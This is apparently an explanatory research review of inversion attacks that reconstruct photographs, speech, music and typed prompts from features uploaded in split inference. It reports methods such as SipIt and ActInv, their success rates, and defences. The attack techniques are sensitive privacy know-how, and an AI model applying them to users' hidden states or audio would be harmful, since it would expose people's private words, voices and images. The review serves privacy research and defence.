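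FIA-Flow also worked on COCO, a different collection whose photographs often show several objects. Ren and colleagues ran an object detector on the originals and the reconstructions. In reconstructions from the features of ResNet-50's first group of layers, the detector found 69.0 per cent of the original objects again in roughly the right place. In reconstructions from the last block, it found 23.6 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent after alignment alone.

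How much an encoder reveals at a given depth depends partly on its training. Zhang and colleagues found CLIP easier to invert than ordinary classifiers, and suggested that an encoder meant for many tasks has to keep more of the image. DINOv2's relatively high score in the table fits this explanation. On faces, however, Qiu and colleagues got their worst results from a version of CLIP.

Researchers also disagree about how easily transformers can be inverted. Zhang and colleagues found them harder to invert than convolutional networks, but Chen and colleagues found them much easier, with an SSIM of 0.955 after nine of twelve blocks. Patch size may explain the difference. The smaller transformer in Chen and colleagues' test used 192 numbers to describe each patch of 48 colour values, so it had room to keep all of the patch's information. Zhang and colleagues attacked a standard ViT-base, which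 uses 768 numbers for a patch of 768 colour values.

### Recovered or invented

A generator draws something plausible even when the features contain almost nothing, so a convincing picture does not prove a leak. For example, the only input to FIA-Flow's correction step is u₀, which the attacker computed from z, so by the data-processing inequality the step can't add information about the photograph. Yet at ResNet-50's last block, the step raised class recognition from 4.4 to 36.8 per cent, while PSNR barely changed, from 20.36 to 20.31 decibels, and SSIM fell from 0.603 to 0.584.

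The blurred picture probably already contained evidence of the object's class, but in a form the classifier couldn't use. The generator turned this faint evidence into a clear object. A blind guess would be right only once in 1,000 attempts, so the attack did recover the class in many cases. The added fur, leaves or brickwork matched the original no better than the blur did, so the pixel scores don't show that the attack recovered those details.

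Class recognition is also a weak test of privacy, because in split inference with a classifier the server is supposed to learn the class. An attack could infer "golden retriever" from the features, generate an image of a random golden retriever and pass the test without revealing anything else about the victim's dog. A better test would check whether the reconstruction reveals facts the server doesn't need, such as who is in the picture or the text on a sign in the background.

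In the ResNet-50 rows, the classifier used to score the reconstructions has the same architecture as the attacked network, which could inflate the scores. Ren and colleagues also tested Deep Image Prior, an older white-box search that adjusts an image until its features match. The classifier recognised 27.3 per cent of the search's reconstructions from ResNet-50's last block, but the language model GPT-4o-mini found the same main object in only 9.4 per cent. The search may have produced patterns that only a ResNet-50 recognises. This is less likely with FIA-Flow, which never uses the encoder's weights, and the DINOv2 and Swin results avoid the problem because the classifier is a different kind of network from the one attacked.

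Language models are not reliable judges either. Ren and colleagues had a model describe the original and the reconstruction separately, then decide whether the descriptions matched. For FIA-Flow at ResNet-50's last block, GPT-4o-mini found a match in 18.0 per cent of cases and Qwen2-VL in 66.2 per cent. Qwen2-VL even judged 35.0 per cent of the blurred pictures from alignment alone to be a match. Ren and colleagues suggest in the supplement that Qwen2-VL may be better at recognising fine detail, but it may just accept looser matches. In one pair counted as a match, the original showed runners in shirts with Texas A&M and Reliant Energy logos, while the description of the reconstruction mentioned runners in coloured shirts but no logos.

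Generating more detail can raise a match score without bringing the picture closer to the original. When Ren and colleagues used ten correction steps instead of one, GPT-4o-mini's match rate rose from 18.0 to 38.3 per cent, but the PSNR fell from 20.3 to 19.2 decibels and class recognition stayed at 37 per cent.

Some measures can't detect invented details. NIQE and the Inception Score, which several of these studies report, rate how natural or varied the images look without comparing them with the originals. Li and colleagues found that an older search got the best NIQE score at their deepest cut, even though its reconstructions were almost pure noise. The object-detector test does use the originals, but it counts only how many of their objects are found again, so one older attack's score didn't drop when it added a backpack that wasn't in the photograph.

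Changing the generator helps show how much of a reconstruction comes from the features. Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms and used it to reconstruct the same varied photographs. At CLIP's third layer, reconstruction error (LPIPS) rose only from 0.037 to 0.043, so the features determined nearly everything in the picture. At the last layer it rose from 0.186 to 0.494, so much of the detail in the earlier reconstructions from deep layers had depended on a suitable generator.

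An attacker who doesn't have the original can test a reconstruction by generating several pictures from the same features. Perera and colleagues object that FIA-Flow returns only one picture, although many photographs can share the same features. Their own method predicts an average latent and how far each of its numbers could vary, then generates different pictures within that range. Any detail that changes between pictures is a guess, but one that stays the same could still come from the prior.

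FIA-Flow's scores fall with depth, which is evidence that the generator does not invent everything. The same generator produced all four ResNet-50 results, so the scores would be about equal if the features contributed nothing. Instead, class recognition stays close to its ceiling through the third group of layers and then drops by almost half, while the PSNR falls from 30.0 to 20.3 decibels. The early features determine most of the photograph. Features from the last block determine its rough colours and layout and often the kind of object, and the generator supplies much of the rest.

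An invented detail in a reconstructed face can lead someone to identify the wrong person. GLASS and the attack by Qiu and colleagues can each produce a sharp, natural face from poor features. Both studies measure how closely that face resembles the original image, but neither measures whether the person can be re-identified from it.

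## Recovering speech and music from audio features

Engineers deliberately turned uploaded audio features back into speech more than a decade before researchers inverted image classifiers. In 2000, mobile phones lacked the computing power to recognise more than a small vocabulary. A server could do better, but mobile voice calls compressed and sometimes damaged the speech on its way there. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, therefore published a standard in which the phone computes features and sends them to the server as data. *Enabling New Speech Driven Services for Mobile Devices* (Pearce, 2000) reports that recognition accuracy for spoken digits over a very poor mobile connection was about 92 per cent with features and 78 per cent with ordinary coded speech.

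### Rebuilding speech on purpose

Under the ETSI standard, the phone cuts speech into overlapping 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, it measures the strength of the sound at each frequency and adds up the strengths within each of 23 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which is modeled on human hearing, so they get wider as frequency increases. The logarithms of the 23 totals are log-mel features, which many neural networks for audio take as input.

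The phone then converts the log-mel features into cepstral coefficients:

C_n = Σ log(m_j) cos(πn(j − ½)/23)

Here m_j is the total for band j, and the sum runs over all 23 bands. The coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum at low n and finer ripples as n increases. The phone keeps C₀ to C₁₂, discards the other ten and adds a measure of loudness. It compresses these 14 numbers to 44 bits per frame, which comes to 4,800 bits a second with error checking and formatting. Uncompressed telephone speech, at 8,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample, takes 128,000 bits a second.

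These features leave out the pitch of the voice. When someone speaks a vowel, the vocal folds open and close at a regular rate, and the sound has energy only at multiples of that rate, called harmonics. A voice with a pitch of 100 hertz has harmonics at 100, 200, 300 hertz and so on. The mouth and tongue strengthen some harmonics and weaken others, and this pattern distinguishes one vowel from another. The cepstral coefficients describe the overall pattern but are too coarse to show the separate harmonics, so they indicate which vowel someone spoke but not directly how high the voice was.

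In 2003, ETSI extended its standards so that the phone also sent the pitch and a voicing label, which marks each frame as voiced, unvoiced, mixed or without speech. This added 800 bits a second. Pitch helps a server recognise speech in languages such as Mandarin and Thai, where pitch distinguishes words. It also lets the server rebuild the speech. *The ETSI Extended Distributed Speech Recognition (DSR) Standards* (Ramabadran, Sorin and colleagues, 2003) explains that a bank or broker might store the features of a spoken transaction so that a person could listen to the transaction later.

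To rebuild a voiced frame, the server adds together one sine wave for each harmonic. If the vocal folds repeat their cycle every P samples, harmonic k has the frequency

f_k = 8000k / P

With P = 80, there are 40 harmonics up to 4,000 hertz. The server must estimate their 40 strengths from 13 coefficients, and many different sets of strengths fit. Like an attacker, it uses a prior to choose one. It replaces the ten missing coefficients with averages for that pitch from a large speech database, and it assumes that the strengths follow a combination of 23 fixed curves. The features also don't record how the waves line up in time, so the server estimates this for voiced sounds and chooses it at random for unvoiced ones.

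The rebuilt speech was nearly as easy to understand as the original. In a rhyme test, listeners heard a word and chose between two that differed only in their first consonant. Without background noise, they scored 93.0 with rebuilt speech and 95.7 with the original. Street noise widened the gap, with scores of 85.0 and 92.4. Ramabadran and colleagues also had professional transcribers write down passages from the *Wall Street Journal*. The transcribers got 1.0 per cent of words wrong in speech rebuilt with the basic version of the standard and 0.5 per cent in the original recordings.

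An attacker would not need the extra 800 bits. *Speech feature extraction and reconstruction* (Milner, 2008) describes a method that predicts pitch and voicing from the cepstral coefficients, so it can rebuild the speech from the coefficients alone. Features used only for machine recognition could therefore be turned back into audible speech.

Neural-network features can preserve speech even when the network's task is unrelated to recognising words. In *Reconstructing Speech From CNN Embeddings*, Comanducci, Bestagini and colleagues (2021) attacked convolutional networks of two designs, trained for six classification tasks. They had only query access, and they measured success by running a speech recogniser on the reconstructions. The content of the speech survived whenever they took features from before the fully connected layers. Zecheng He and colleagues had also seen image reconstructions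 deteriorate sharply at the fully connected layers. Xianglong Zhang, Haoming Luo and colleagues presented *InverCRS*, a generative audio attack on collaborative recognition systems, at the distributed computing conference ICDCS in 2025.

### An office sensor that uploads one vector per second

All the ETSI features arrive 100 times a second, fast enough to follow individual speech sounds. In *From Sound to Occupancy*, Chae and Son (2026) tested sending features only once a second from a device meant to control office lights and ventilation. The usual infrared motion sensors can report a room as empty while someone sits reading, but a microphone can pick up typing, coughs and page turns. It can also pick up conversations, so Chae and Son keep the audio on the device.

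For each second of sound, the device computes log-mel features in 64 bands at 100 points in time, or 6,400 numbers. A small convolutional network reduces these to a vector of 32 numbers. The device uploads this vector, and the server uses it to estimate whether a person made a sound during that second. A separate program on the server would combine many hours of these vectors to decide whether the room is occupied, though Chae and Son have not yet tested the two parts together.

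They assumed an attacker who has broken into the server and knows the encoder. But their attacks use the encoder only to produce training pairs, so an attacker who can only query it could run them too. The speech came from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, and the encoder's training data included none of the target speakers.

To recover words, Chae and Son trained a decoder on 2,703 recordings to turn the uploaded vectors back into log-mel features. A standard algorithm converted these into sound, and the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed it. They counted how many of the original words appeared in the transcript in the right order. For example, if someone says "meet me at the bank at noon" and the transcript reads "we met the bank noon today", the attack has recovered three of the seven words. The score ignores extra words because Whisper produces long, made-up transcripts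 when the sound is unintelligible.

A network for identifying speakers was trained on 1,319 recordings of 40 people, labelled by name, and tested on 1,301 other recordings of the same people. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. Another network predicted the speaker's sex. Always choosing the more common sex would be right 53 per cent of the time.

The table compares these attacks with how well the server can detect human sounds in real office recordings. The AUC, which measures detection, is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random second with a human sound than to a random second without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

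| What the device sends | Numbers per second | Words recovered | Speaker identified | Sex identified | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel features, 100 times a second | 6,400 | 94.3% | 98.2% | 94.3% | not tested |
| Mean and spread of each log-mel band | 128 | 0.8% | 97.8% | 88.6% | 0.68 |
| Loudness only, 80 times a second | 80 | 0.9% | 22.4% | 55.8% | 0.62 |
| Encoder's vector | 32 | 0.9% | 76.8% | 81.9% | 0.83 |
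| The same, with background removed | 32 | 0.7% | 68.6% | 75.3% | 0.87 |

Whisper recovered 94.5 per cent of the words from the original recordings, so the full log-mel features lost almost nothing. When the device sent only one summary per second, the attack recovered at most 1 per cent of the words, but it could still identify most of the speakers.

### Losing the words but keeping the speaker

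The simplest summary in the table shows why features can lose the words but preserve qualities of the voice. It consists of the mean and spread of each log-mel band over one second. Shuffling the 100 moments within that second would change neither, so the summary doesn't record the order of the sounds. "Dog" and "god" would have much the same summary, but a deep voice would still be deep, because its depth doesn't depend on that order. Chae and Son suggest that pitch range and timbre, the characteristic colour of a voice, survive because they stay fairly stable over a whole recording.

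A longer recording probably widens this gap. The attacker gets only one chance to recover the words spoken in each second, but every second adds another measurement of the same voice. The speaker-identification network uses the whole sequence of vectors, and an office sensor could supply hours of them.

It is less clear why the encoder's vectors lose the words. The encoder's convolutions combine neighbouring moments before any averaging over the full second, so the vectors could retain some of the order of the sounds. They also have enough room for the words. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so speech at two or three words a second needs about 40 bits, while a vector's 32 numbers take up 1,024 bits in the usual format. The encoder's training doesn't reward keeping the words, but the vector's size and slow rate don't prove that they are gone.

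Chae and Son write that their result shows "our decoder and recognizer fail, not that every attacker would". Their decoder was a modest network trained from scratch on recordings of 40 people. Pretrained generators greatly improved the image attacks, but Chae and Son did not try a comparable speech generator.

The evidence that the features reveal who is speaking is stronger, because an attack succeeded, but the test favoured the attacker. The speech was clean and close to the microphone, whereas a ceiling sensor would hear more distant voices mixed with room noise. The attacker also knew all 40 candidates and had labelled recordings of each, though an employer could easily have a list of the people in an office and recordings of their voices from meetings. Chae and Son assigned alternate recordings of each speaker to training and testing, so some of the test recordings probably came from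 the same reading session as the training ones. Part of the success may have come from recognising a microphone or a room.

### Removing the speaker

An occupancy sensor does not need to identify speakers, so its designer can try to remove that information without harming detection. Chae and Son tried several ways of doing this. One step removes background sound by subtracting, from each frequency band, the level that the sound exceeds 90 per cent of the time over ten seconds. This was meant to make the sensor work in different rooms. It improved detection and also reduced speaker identification from 76.8 to 68.6 per cent.

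Speaker-adversarial training targets identity directly. While the encoder trains, a second network, the adversary, tries to name the speaker from the encoder's vectors, choosing among 251 people in the training recordings. The encoder's weights change to minimise

L_sound − λL_speaker

Here L_sound is the error in detecting sounds, and L_speaker is the adversary's error. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's score improves when the adversary's error rises, while the adversary keeps adjusting to whatever the encoder still reveals. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the speaker.

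The device can also send a shorter vector, or finish the classification and upload only the probabilities for 16 types of sound, such as speech, laughter and typing. All versions below include background removal, and those with adversarial training use λ = 3.

| What the device sends | Speaker identified | Sex identified | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numbers | 68.6% | 75.3% | 0.87 |
| 32 numbers, adversarial training | 55.3% | 60.1% | 0.87 |
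| 8 numbers | 46.6% | 66.7% | 0.86 |
| 8 numbers, adversarial training | 33.6% | 85.5% | 0.74 |
| 16 class probabilities | 47.1% | 65.4% | 0.87 |
| 16 class probabilities, adversarial training | 37.5% | 60.3% | 0.87 |

Several of these versions reduce identification to between 38 and 55 per cent without noticeably harming detection. Even the lowest rate, 37.5 per cent, is 15 times the chance rate. Shortening the vector to eight numbers worked better than adversarial training at the original length. But Chae and Son trained each version only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

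Combining the eight-number vector with adversarial training gave the lowest identification rate but made detection much worse. It also raised the attacker's success at guessing the speaker's sex from 66.7 to 85.5 per cent. Identification can become harder while guessing sex becomes easier, because knowing a speaker's sex does little to identify them. In a group of 40 with equal numbers of men and women, it only improves a guess from one in 40 to one in 20. The adversary had to name speakers, so the training did not penalise the encoder for revealing a trait that many of them share.

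Sixteen class probabilities can identify a person because the classifier scores some voices as slightly more like laughter or a cough than others, and a recording several seconds long provides many such small differences. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders also relied on the small scores in an image classifier's output. Chae and Son plan to round the probabilities and add noise to them. Another practical drawback of sending only probabilities is that every device must be updated to add a new type of sound.

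Adversarial training might be able to remove more than these results suggest, because the adversary was weaker than the network that later attacked the vectors. The adversary used only the average and maximum of each recording's vectors, whereas the attacking network used the full sequence. However, a stronger attacker might also identify more people. Chae and Son advise assuming the uploaded data can identify speakers until someone has tested it in real rooms.

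### How much music survives

Researchers can use music to test the effect of time resolution across a much wider range of encoders. They often share embeddings of songs when licences prevent them from sharing the recordings. In *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) tried to reconstruct five-second clips from the embeddings of four widely used encoders. VGGish and ConvNeXt classify sounds, CLAP matches sounds with written descriptions, and EnCodec compresses audio for its own decoder to reconstruct.

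To compare the encoders fairly, Glytsos and McFee used the same diffusion generator, Stable Audio Open, for all of them. They replaced its usual input, a text description, with embeddings and trained a separate copy for each type of embedding, using about 220,000 tracks. They also made each moment of the output depend only on embeddings from within one second of it, so that the generator didn't have to learn how the two line up in time. Because Stable Audio Open was originally trained on instrumental music and sound effects, they removed the vocals from every track.

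They tested the copies on 26,367 tracks by artists who were not in the training set. For each reconstruction, they ranked all the original clips by similarity and checked whether the right one came first. Random guessing would succeed about 0.004 per cent of the time. They also used a music classifier to choose ten descriptive tags for the original and ten for the reconstruction, then counted how many matched.

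| Embedding | Points in time per clip | Numbers per clip | Right track first | Tags in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 6 or 7 | about 800 | 0.4% | 73% |
| CLAP, whole clip | 1 | 512 | 0.6% | 75% |
| CLAP, each second separately | 5 | 2,560 | 2.4% | 77% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies averaged | 16 or 17 | about 13,000 | 9.4% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept | 16 or 17 | about 90,000 | 35.2% | 81% |
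| EnCodec | 750 | 96,000 | 89.4% | 85% |

The best evidence about resolution comes from comparing different outputs of the same encoder, since the weights don't change. Running CLAP on each second instead of the whole clip quadrupled the rate at which the right track came first. ConvNeXt's final layer divides the frequencies into seven positions, and keeping these separate instead of averaging over them raised that rate from 9.4 to 35.2 per cent. Frequency detail therefore matters as well as timing. The occupancy study supports this. Its loudness signal had 80 values a second but no frequency information, and the attack recovered less than 1 per cent of the words from it.

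EnCodec's embeddings contain only slightly more numbers than ConvNeXt's fuller embeddings, but they led to the right track two and a half times as often. They describe 750 moments per clip, compared with 16 or 17 for ConvNeXt's. EnCodec is also trained to preserve the sound, while a classifier needs only enough detail to tell one type of sound from another. Since the encoders also differ in design and training data, this comparison can't show how much each difference contributes.

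VGGish's 0.4 per cent is about 100 times the chance rate, so its embeddings contain some information specific to each track. Reconstructions from VGGish and CLAP often had the wrong notes or timing but kept a similar texture and mix of instruments. Similarly, the per-second vectors for speech lost the words but kept the character of the voice. The tag scores fit this pattern but are weak evidence by themselves, because unrelated songs can share common tags.

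The shared generator could not use everything in the embeddings. EnCodec's own decoder led to the right track every time, while the generator did so 89.4 per cent of the time, but the decoder also received a volume setting that the generator did not. The rates for the other encoders could be too low for the same reason, and those encoders have no decoders of their own to compare against. Glytsos and McFee present their test as a standard comparison, not as the strongest possible attack.

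An embedding can also reveal which song it came from even when the music can't be reconstructed well. Anyone with a copy of the song can run it through the same public encoder and compare the two embeddings. If the clips are identical, the embeddings will match. The attack on the office sensor likewise identified speakers from the uploaded vectors without first reconstructing their voices.

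## Recovering prompts from language-model hidden states

A typed prompt is easier to recover exactly than a photograph or a recording, because it is a sequence of items from a fixed list, while pixels and sound levels can take almost any value. An attacker can run a guessed item through the encoder and check whether it reproduces the features. In 2025, researchers used this method to recover whole prompts word for word from features deep inside language models.

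### How a prompt becomes hidden states

A language model first divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The open model Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Llama 3 has about 128,000. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which gives it a vector of 4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, mixing in information from earlier positions, and the updated vectors are called hidden states. In these models, later tokens don't affect earlier positions, so the hidden state of the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

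*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) splits Mistral 7B between a user's graphics card and a rented cloud machine. The user's card looks up the token embeddings and runs the first two and last two of the model's 32 layers. The cloud machine runs the 28 layers in between, so it never receives the text itself. For each token, the user uploads a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 8 kilobytes. Identifying one token out of 32,000 takes only 15 bits, so the hidden state has over 4,000 times as many bits as it needs to identify its token.

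Outside auditors, as well as a cloud server, might see hidden states. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers auditors who could use these states to detect false answers or attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

### Why different prompts give different states

A toy model with a single weight shows why prompts rarely share a hidden state. Its vocabulary has three tokens, "Ann", "Bob" and "called", with embeddings 1, 2 and 3. Each hidden state is the embedding of the current token plus the previous state multiplied by the weight a:

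h_t = e_t + a · h_{t−1}

If a = 0.1, "Ann called Bob" produces the states 1, 3.1 and 2.31, and "Bob called Ann" produces 2, 3.2 and 1.32. The last state alone identifies the prompt, because its digits are the token numbers in reverse order.

If a = 1, both prompts end in the state 6, because the model simply adds up the embeddings and loses their order. In general, the difference between the two last states is

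(2 + 3a + a²) − (1 + 3a + 2a²) = 1 − a²

This is zero only when a is 1 or −1. A value of a picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equalling either value.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves the same kind of result for real models with billions of weights. It assumes that every operation in the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness shared by polynomials and exponentials. The squared distance between the last states of two prompts is then a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the two isolated points in the toy model. The proof rules out the first case by constructing, for any two different prompts, a setting of the weights that gives them different last states. For example, the weights can make the model copy the first token on which the prompts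 differ to the last position.

Random starting weights therefore give different prompts different last states with probability one. The proof then shows that training preserves this property, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. The result holds for any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and for all prompts up to a fixed length.

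The theorem does not cover activation functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU, or models deliberately altered, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. It also assumes exact arithmetic and gives no minimum distance between states. In the toy model, rounding 2.31 to 2.3 erases the first word from the last state, and real computers also round. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, one hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, while each token takes about 17 bits to identify. There are therefore more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible last states, so some of these prompts must share a last state.

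Such collisions seem extremely rare among prompts that people might write. The researchers compared the last states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. In Llama 3.1, the smallest distance between two states grew from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.620 after the last.

### Recovering one token at a time

In split inference, the server receives the state at every position, so recovering the prompt is much easier than it would be from the last state alone. SipIt, an algorithm from the same researchers, recovers the tokens in order, starting with the first. Suppose an attacker knows that a = 0.1 and has received the states 1, 3.1 and 2.31. The table shows the state that each candidate token would produce, given the tokens already recovered.

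| Position | State received | "Ann" | "Bob" | "called" | Token recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Ann |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | called |
| 3 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 | 3.31 | Bob |

With a vocabulary of three tokens, an attacker using SipIt needs at most nine tests to recover a three-token prompt, compared with 27 for trying every possible prompt. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, SipIt needs at most 640,000 tests, while the number of possible prompts has 91 digits.

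SipIt also tolerates some noise. In the toy model, the candidates at each position are 1 apart, so an error smaller than 0.5 leaves the correct token closest. Rounding the last state to 2.3 therefore doesn't stop SipIt. In general, it succeeds if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates.

SipIt uses the model's weights to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with 65 minutes when tokens were tried in random order. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the attack doesn't rely on assumptions about what people are likely to write. On Llama 3.1 with its weights rounded to 4 bits, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts in about nine minutes each, testing an average of 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary.

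SipIt needs the encoder's weights and the state at every position. In theory the last state determines the prompt, but SipIt cannot efficiently recover the prompt from that state alone. Attacking a database that stores a single vector per document therefore requires other methods, which the next section covers.

### Recovering all the tokens together

Dong and Meng's team published their attacks shortly before SipIt appeared. An earlier method, which tried to choose among all the tokens in the vocabulary at once, recovered no tokens even from the second layer of Llama 2. The team's Embedding Recovery attack instead searches for vectors, one at each position, that reproduce the observed hidden states, then replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding.

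In deeper layers, the search becomes unstable because tiny changes in the input vectors can produce very large changes in the mismatch. A second attack, Token Basis Selection, keeps the search stable by writing each input vector as a combination of 4,096 fixed directions and limiting how much of each direction it can use.

The table gives the attack's results on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, using a 32-layer version of Llama 2. The F1 score combines the share of original tokens the attack recovered with the share of its output tokens that were correct.

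| Layer attacked | Attack | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.6% | 88.2% |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.1% | 87.9% |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2% | 82.6% |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7% | 69.1% |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4% | 75.3% |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4.0% | 56.0% |

The low scores at the last layer come from the search rather than a loss of information, since SipIt's theorem applies there too. Dong and colleagues could not explain why layer 16 gave a lower F1 score than layer 24, but they noticed that many English words came back as Russian or Korean ones.

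Long prompts were also vulnerable. From the middle layer of Llama 3, Token Basis Selection reached F1 scores of about 97 per cent on the 25 longest prompts in each of two medical collections, and 87 per cent on one medical prompt of 4,112 tokens. The attack recovered none of these long prompts perfectly, but its mistakes did little to protect the user. In one prompt, it replaced "friend" with "boyfriend". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no safer than the 8-billion one, although attacking it took seven times as long.

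Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, found that a simpler attack was enough when the device ran only the first five blocks of layers. Their attack, ActInv, starts with the embeddings of random tokens, adjusts the vectors at all positions together for 2,000 steps, and then picks the token nearest to each vector. On general questions and medical consultations, it recovered more than 95 per cent of the tokens from nine of ten models in the Qwen3 and Falcon families, and about 92 per cent from the tenth, the smallest Falcon model.

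On Qwen3-8B, ActInv was as accurate as SipIt and took 0.78 minutes per prompt, compared with SipIt's 4.92. But to save time, Fan and Wang cut the prompts to a tenth of their length for this comparison, which left only about four tokens on average. Injectivity also doesn't give ActInv the same guarantee of exact recovery as SipIt, although Fan and Wang argue that it does. The injectivity theorem covers only real prompts, while ActInv searches among vectors that may not correspond to any token. Two sets of such vectors could produce the same states even if no two prompts do.

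Fan and Wang tested ActInv only on cuts up to the seventh block, so their results also don't show that this kind of search works in deep layers. Embedding Recovery, a similar method, reached an F1 score of just 7.6 per cent at layer 16 of Llama 2.

### Errors that an attacker can detect

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method recovers one position at a time, as SipIt does, but adjusts a vector freely and looks for a matching token only at the end, as ActInv does. It then runs the nearest tokens through the model, in order of distance, until one reproduces the observed state.

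In tests on the last layer of GPT-2 Small with ten-token prompts from web pages, the method recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly when allowed 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5 per cent. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered every prompt and was 27 to 47 times faster, because it tests real tokens throughout the search and stops as soon as one fits.

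Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. The method recovered content words almost perfectly. A reconstructed prompt with a wrong preposition but the right name and diagnosis would fail the exact-match test, yet still expose nearly everything sensitive.

The attacker can also tell which reconstructions are correct without seeing the originals. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran a correctly recovered prompt through the model again, its hidden states matched the target almost perfectly. If a token was wrong, the mismatch by the end of the prompt was about ten billion times as large. Attackers reconstructing the photographs in earlier sections had no such check, because many different images could have closely matching features.

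### Disturbing the hidden states

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the hidden states or delete some of their numbers before upload. Fan and Wang tried several levels of noise on a small Qwen3 model. At the second-highest level, ActInv's output was still 94.5 per cent correct. The highest level reduced this to 3.6 per cent, but it also made the model's answers worse. GPT-4o rated them 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.16 at the lowest noise level. Dong and colleagues saw the same problem when they randomly deleted numbers. Even when they deleted so many that the model could only guess on a multiple-choice test, their trained decoder still recovered text close in meaning to the original.

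To find a better disturbance, Fan and Wang tried to measure how strongly each layer amplifies an attacker's errors. If a layer multiplies its input by 0.1, an attacker working backwards turns an error of 0.01 in its output into an error of 0.1 in its input, which is ten times larger. A layer that multiplies by 10 shrinks errors tenfold. Fan and Wang's Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF) should therefore be high for a layer that multiplies by 0.1 and low for one that multiplies by 10.

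The formula appears to rank them the wrong way round. For a layer that multiplies a single number by j, it reduces to

PAF = |j| / √(j² + 1)

This gives 0.10 for the first layer and 0.995 for the second. Fan and Wang's own check also suggests a reversal. They removed one layer at a time and predicted that the attack would improve when the layer had a high PAF. In all four models, it tended to get worse instead, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.81. Their conclusion that activation functions are weak points is therefore doubtful, because it rests on the low PAF of those layers.

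Their defence, PriPert, estimates how much each uploaded number affects the reconstruction error, keeps the numbers with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't use the PAF formula. The table compares PriPert with removing the smallest numbers, using Qwen3-30B and general questions. Answer quality here is the average of GPT-4o's scores for accuracy and completeness.

| Share set to zero | Correct tokens in ActInv's output, smallest removed | Correct tokens, PriPert | Answer quality (0–4), smallest removed | Answer quality, PriPert |
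|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 3.51 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 99.1% | 74.0% | 2.73 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 47.8% | 1.95 | 2.73 |
| 70% | 82.9% | 26.3% | 1.78 | 2.46 |
| 90% | 45.8% | 19.5% | 1.47 | 2.17 |

PriPert is clearly the better of the two, but useful protection still greatly reduces quality. Recovering even half the tokens can also reveal a lot. In Fan and Wang's example with half the numbers removed, the user asked why some people enjoy being scared by horror films and roller coasters. The reconstruction was mostly nonsense, but it still included "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast".

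A stronger attacker might recover more. The server can see which numbers are zero and could leave them out when comparing its guesses with the upload. ActInv doesn't do this, although Fan and Wang argue that it does because it measures the angle between two vectors. A guess's values at the zeroed positions still affect that angle, so the search favours guesses that match zeros the encoder never produced. Fan and Wang also didn't test PriPert against SipIt, which considers only real tokens and might tolerate the disturbance better. PriPert is also slow, taking 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with about one second for the simpler defences.

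### Keeping the first layers secret

Cunningham relies instead on the server not having the weights of the layers that run on the user's device. SipIt can't work without them, because it has to run each candidate token through those layers. Cunningham accepts that this protection fails for an unmodified public model, because the server can download the layers. Each organisation would therefore have to retrain its own embedding matrix and first layers and keep them secret.

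This stops SipIt in its original form, but a trained decoder doesn't need the weights. Cunningham tested a small decoder trained on only about 880 pairs of hidden states and tokens, the equivalent of less than two pages of text. It treated each position separately and chose among all 32,000 tokens.

| Layers run on the user's machine before upload | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
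| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

The results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, so the small differences mean little. Cunningham calls the test a lower bound on the risk, and the tiny training set strongly supports this. A decoder has almost no chance of naming a token it never saw in training, and 880 examples cover at most 880 of the 32,000 tokens. At the two-layer cut, the correct token was among the decoder's top five guesses 62.0 per cent of the time, barely more often than it was the first guess. This suggests that many errors involved tokens missing from the training data. More data could therefore raise the recovery rate considerably, including at the deeper cuts.

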